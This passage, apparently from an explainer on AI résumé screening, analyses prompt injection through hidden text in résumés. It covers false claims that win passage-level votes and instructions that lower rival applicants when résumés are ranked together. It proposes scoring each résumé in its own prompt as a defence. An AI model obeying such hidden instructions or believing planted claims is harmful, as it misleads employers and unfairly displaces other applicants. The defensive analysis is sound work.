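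Voting across passages offers little protection when they all come from one résumé, because the applicant wrote all of them. Suppose a résumé is split into five passages, and a hidden sentence in one falsely says that the applicant has supervised warehouse staff. The other four don't mention supervision, so the model abstains on them and the false claim wins 1 to 0. The rest of her résumé will rarely contradict the claim, and other applicants' files contain no evidence about her work. Evidence against it would usually have to come from an outside source, such as a former employer.

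Isolation still helps the other applicants. When a model ranks résumés together, an instruction hidden in one can push the others down, as in the experiments by Baxi and colleagues. An employer can instead have the model score each résumé in a separate prompt against the same criteria, then sort the scores with ordinary software. The applicant who hid the instruction may still inflate her own score and take someone's place on the shortlist, but her text cannot change how the model reads anyone else's résumé.
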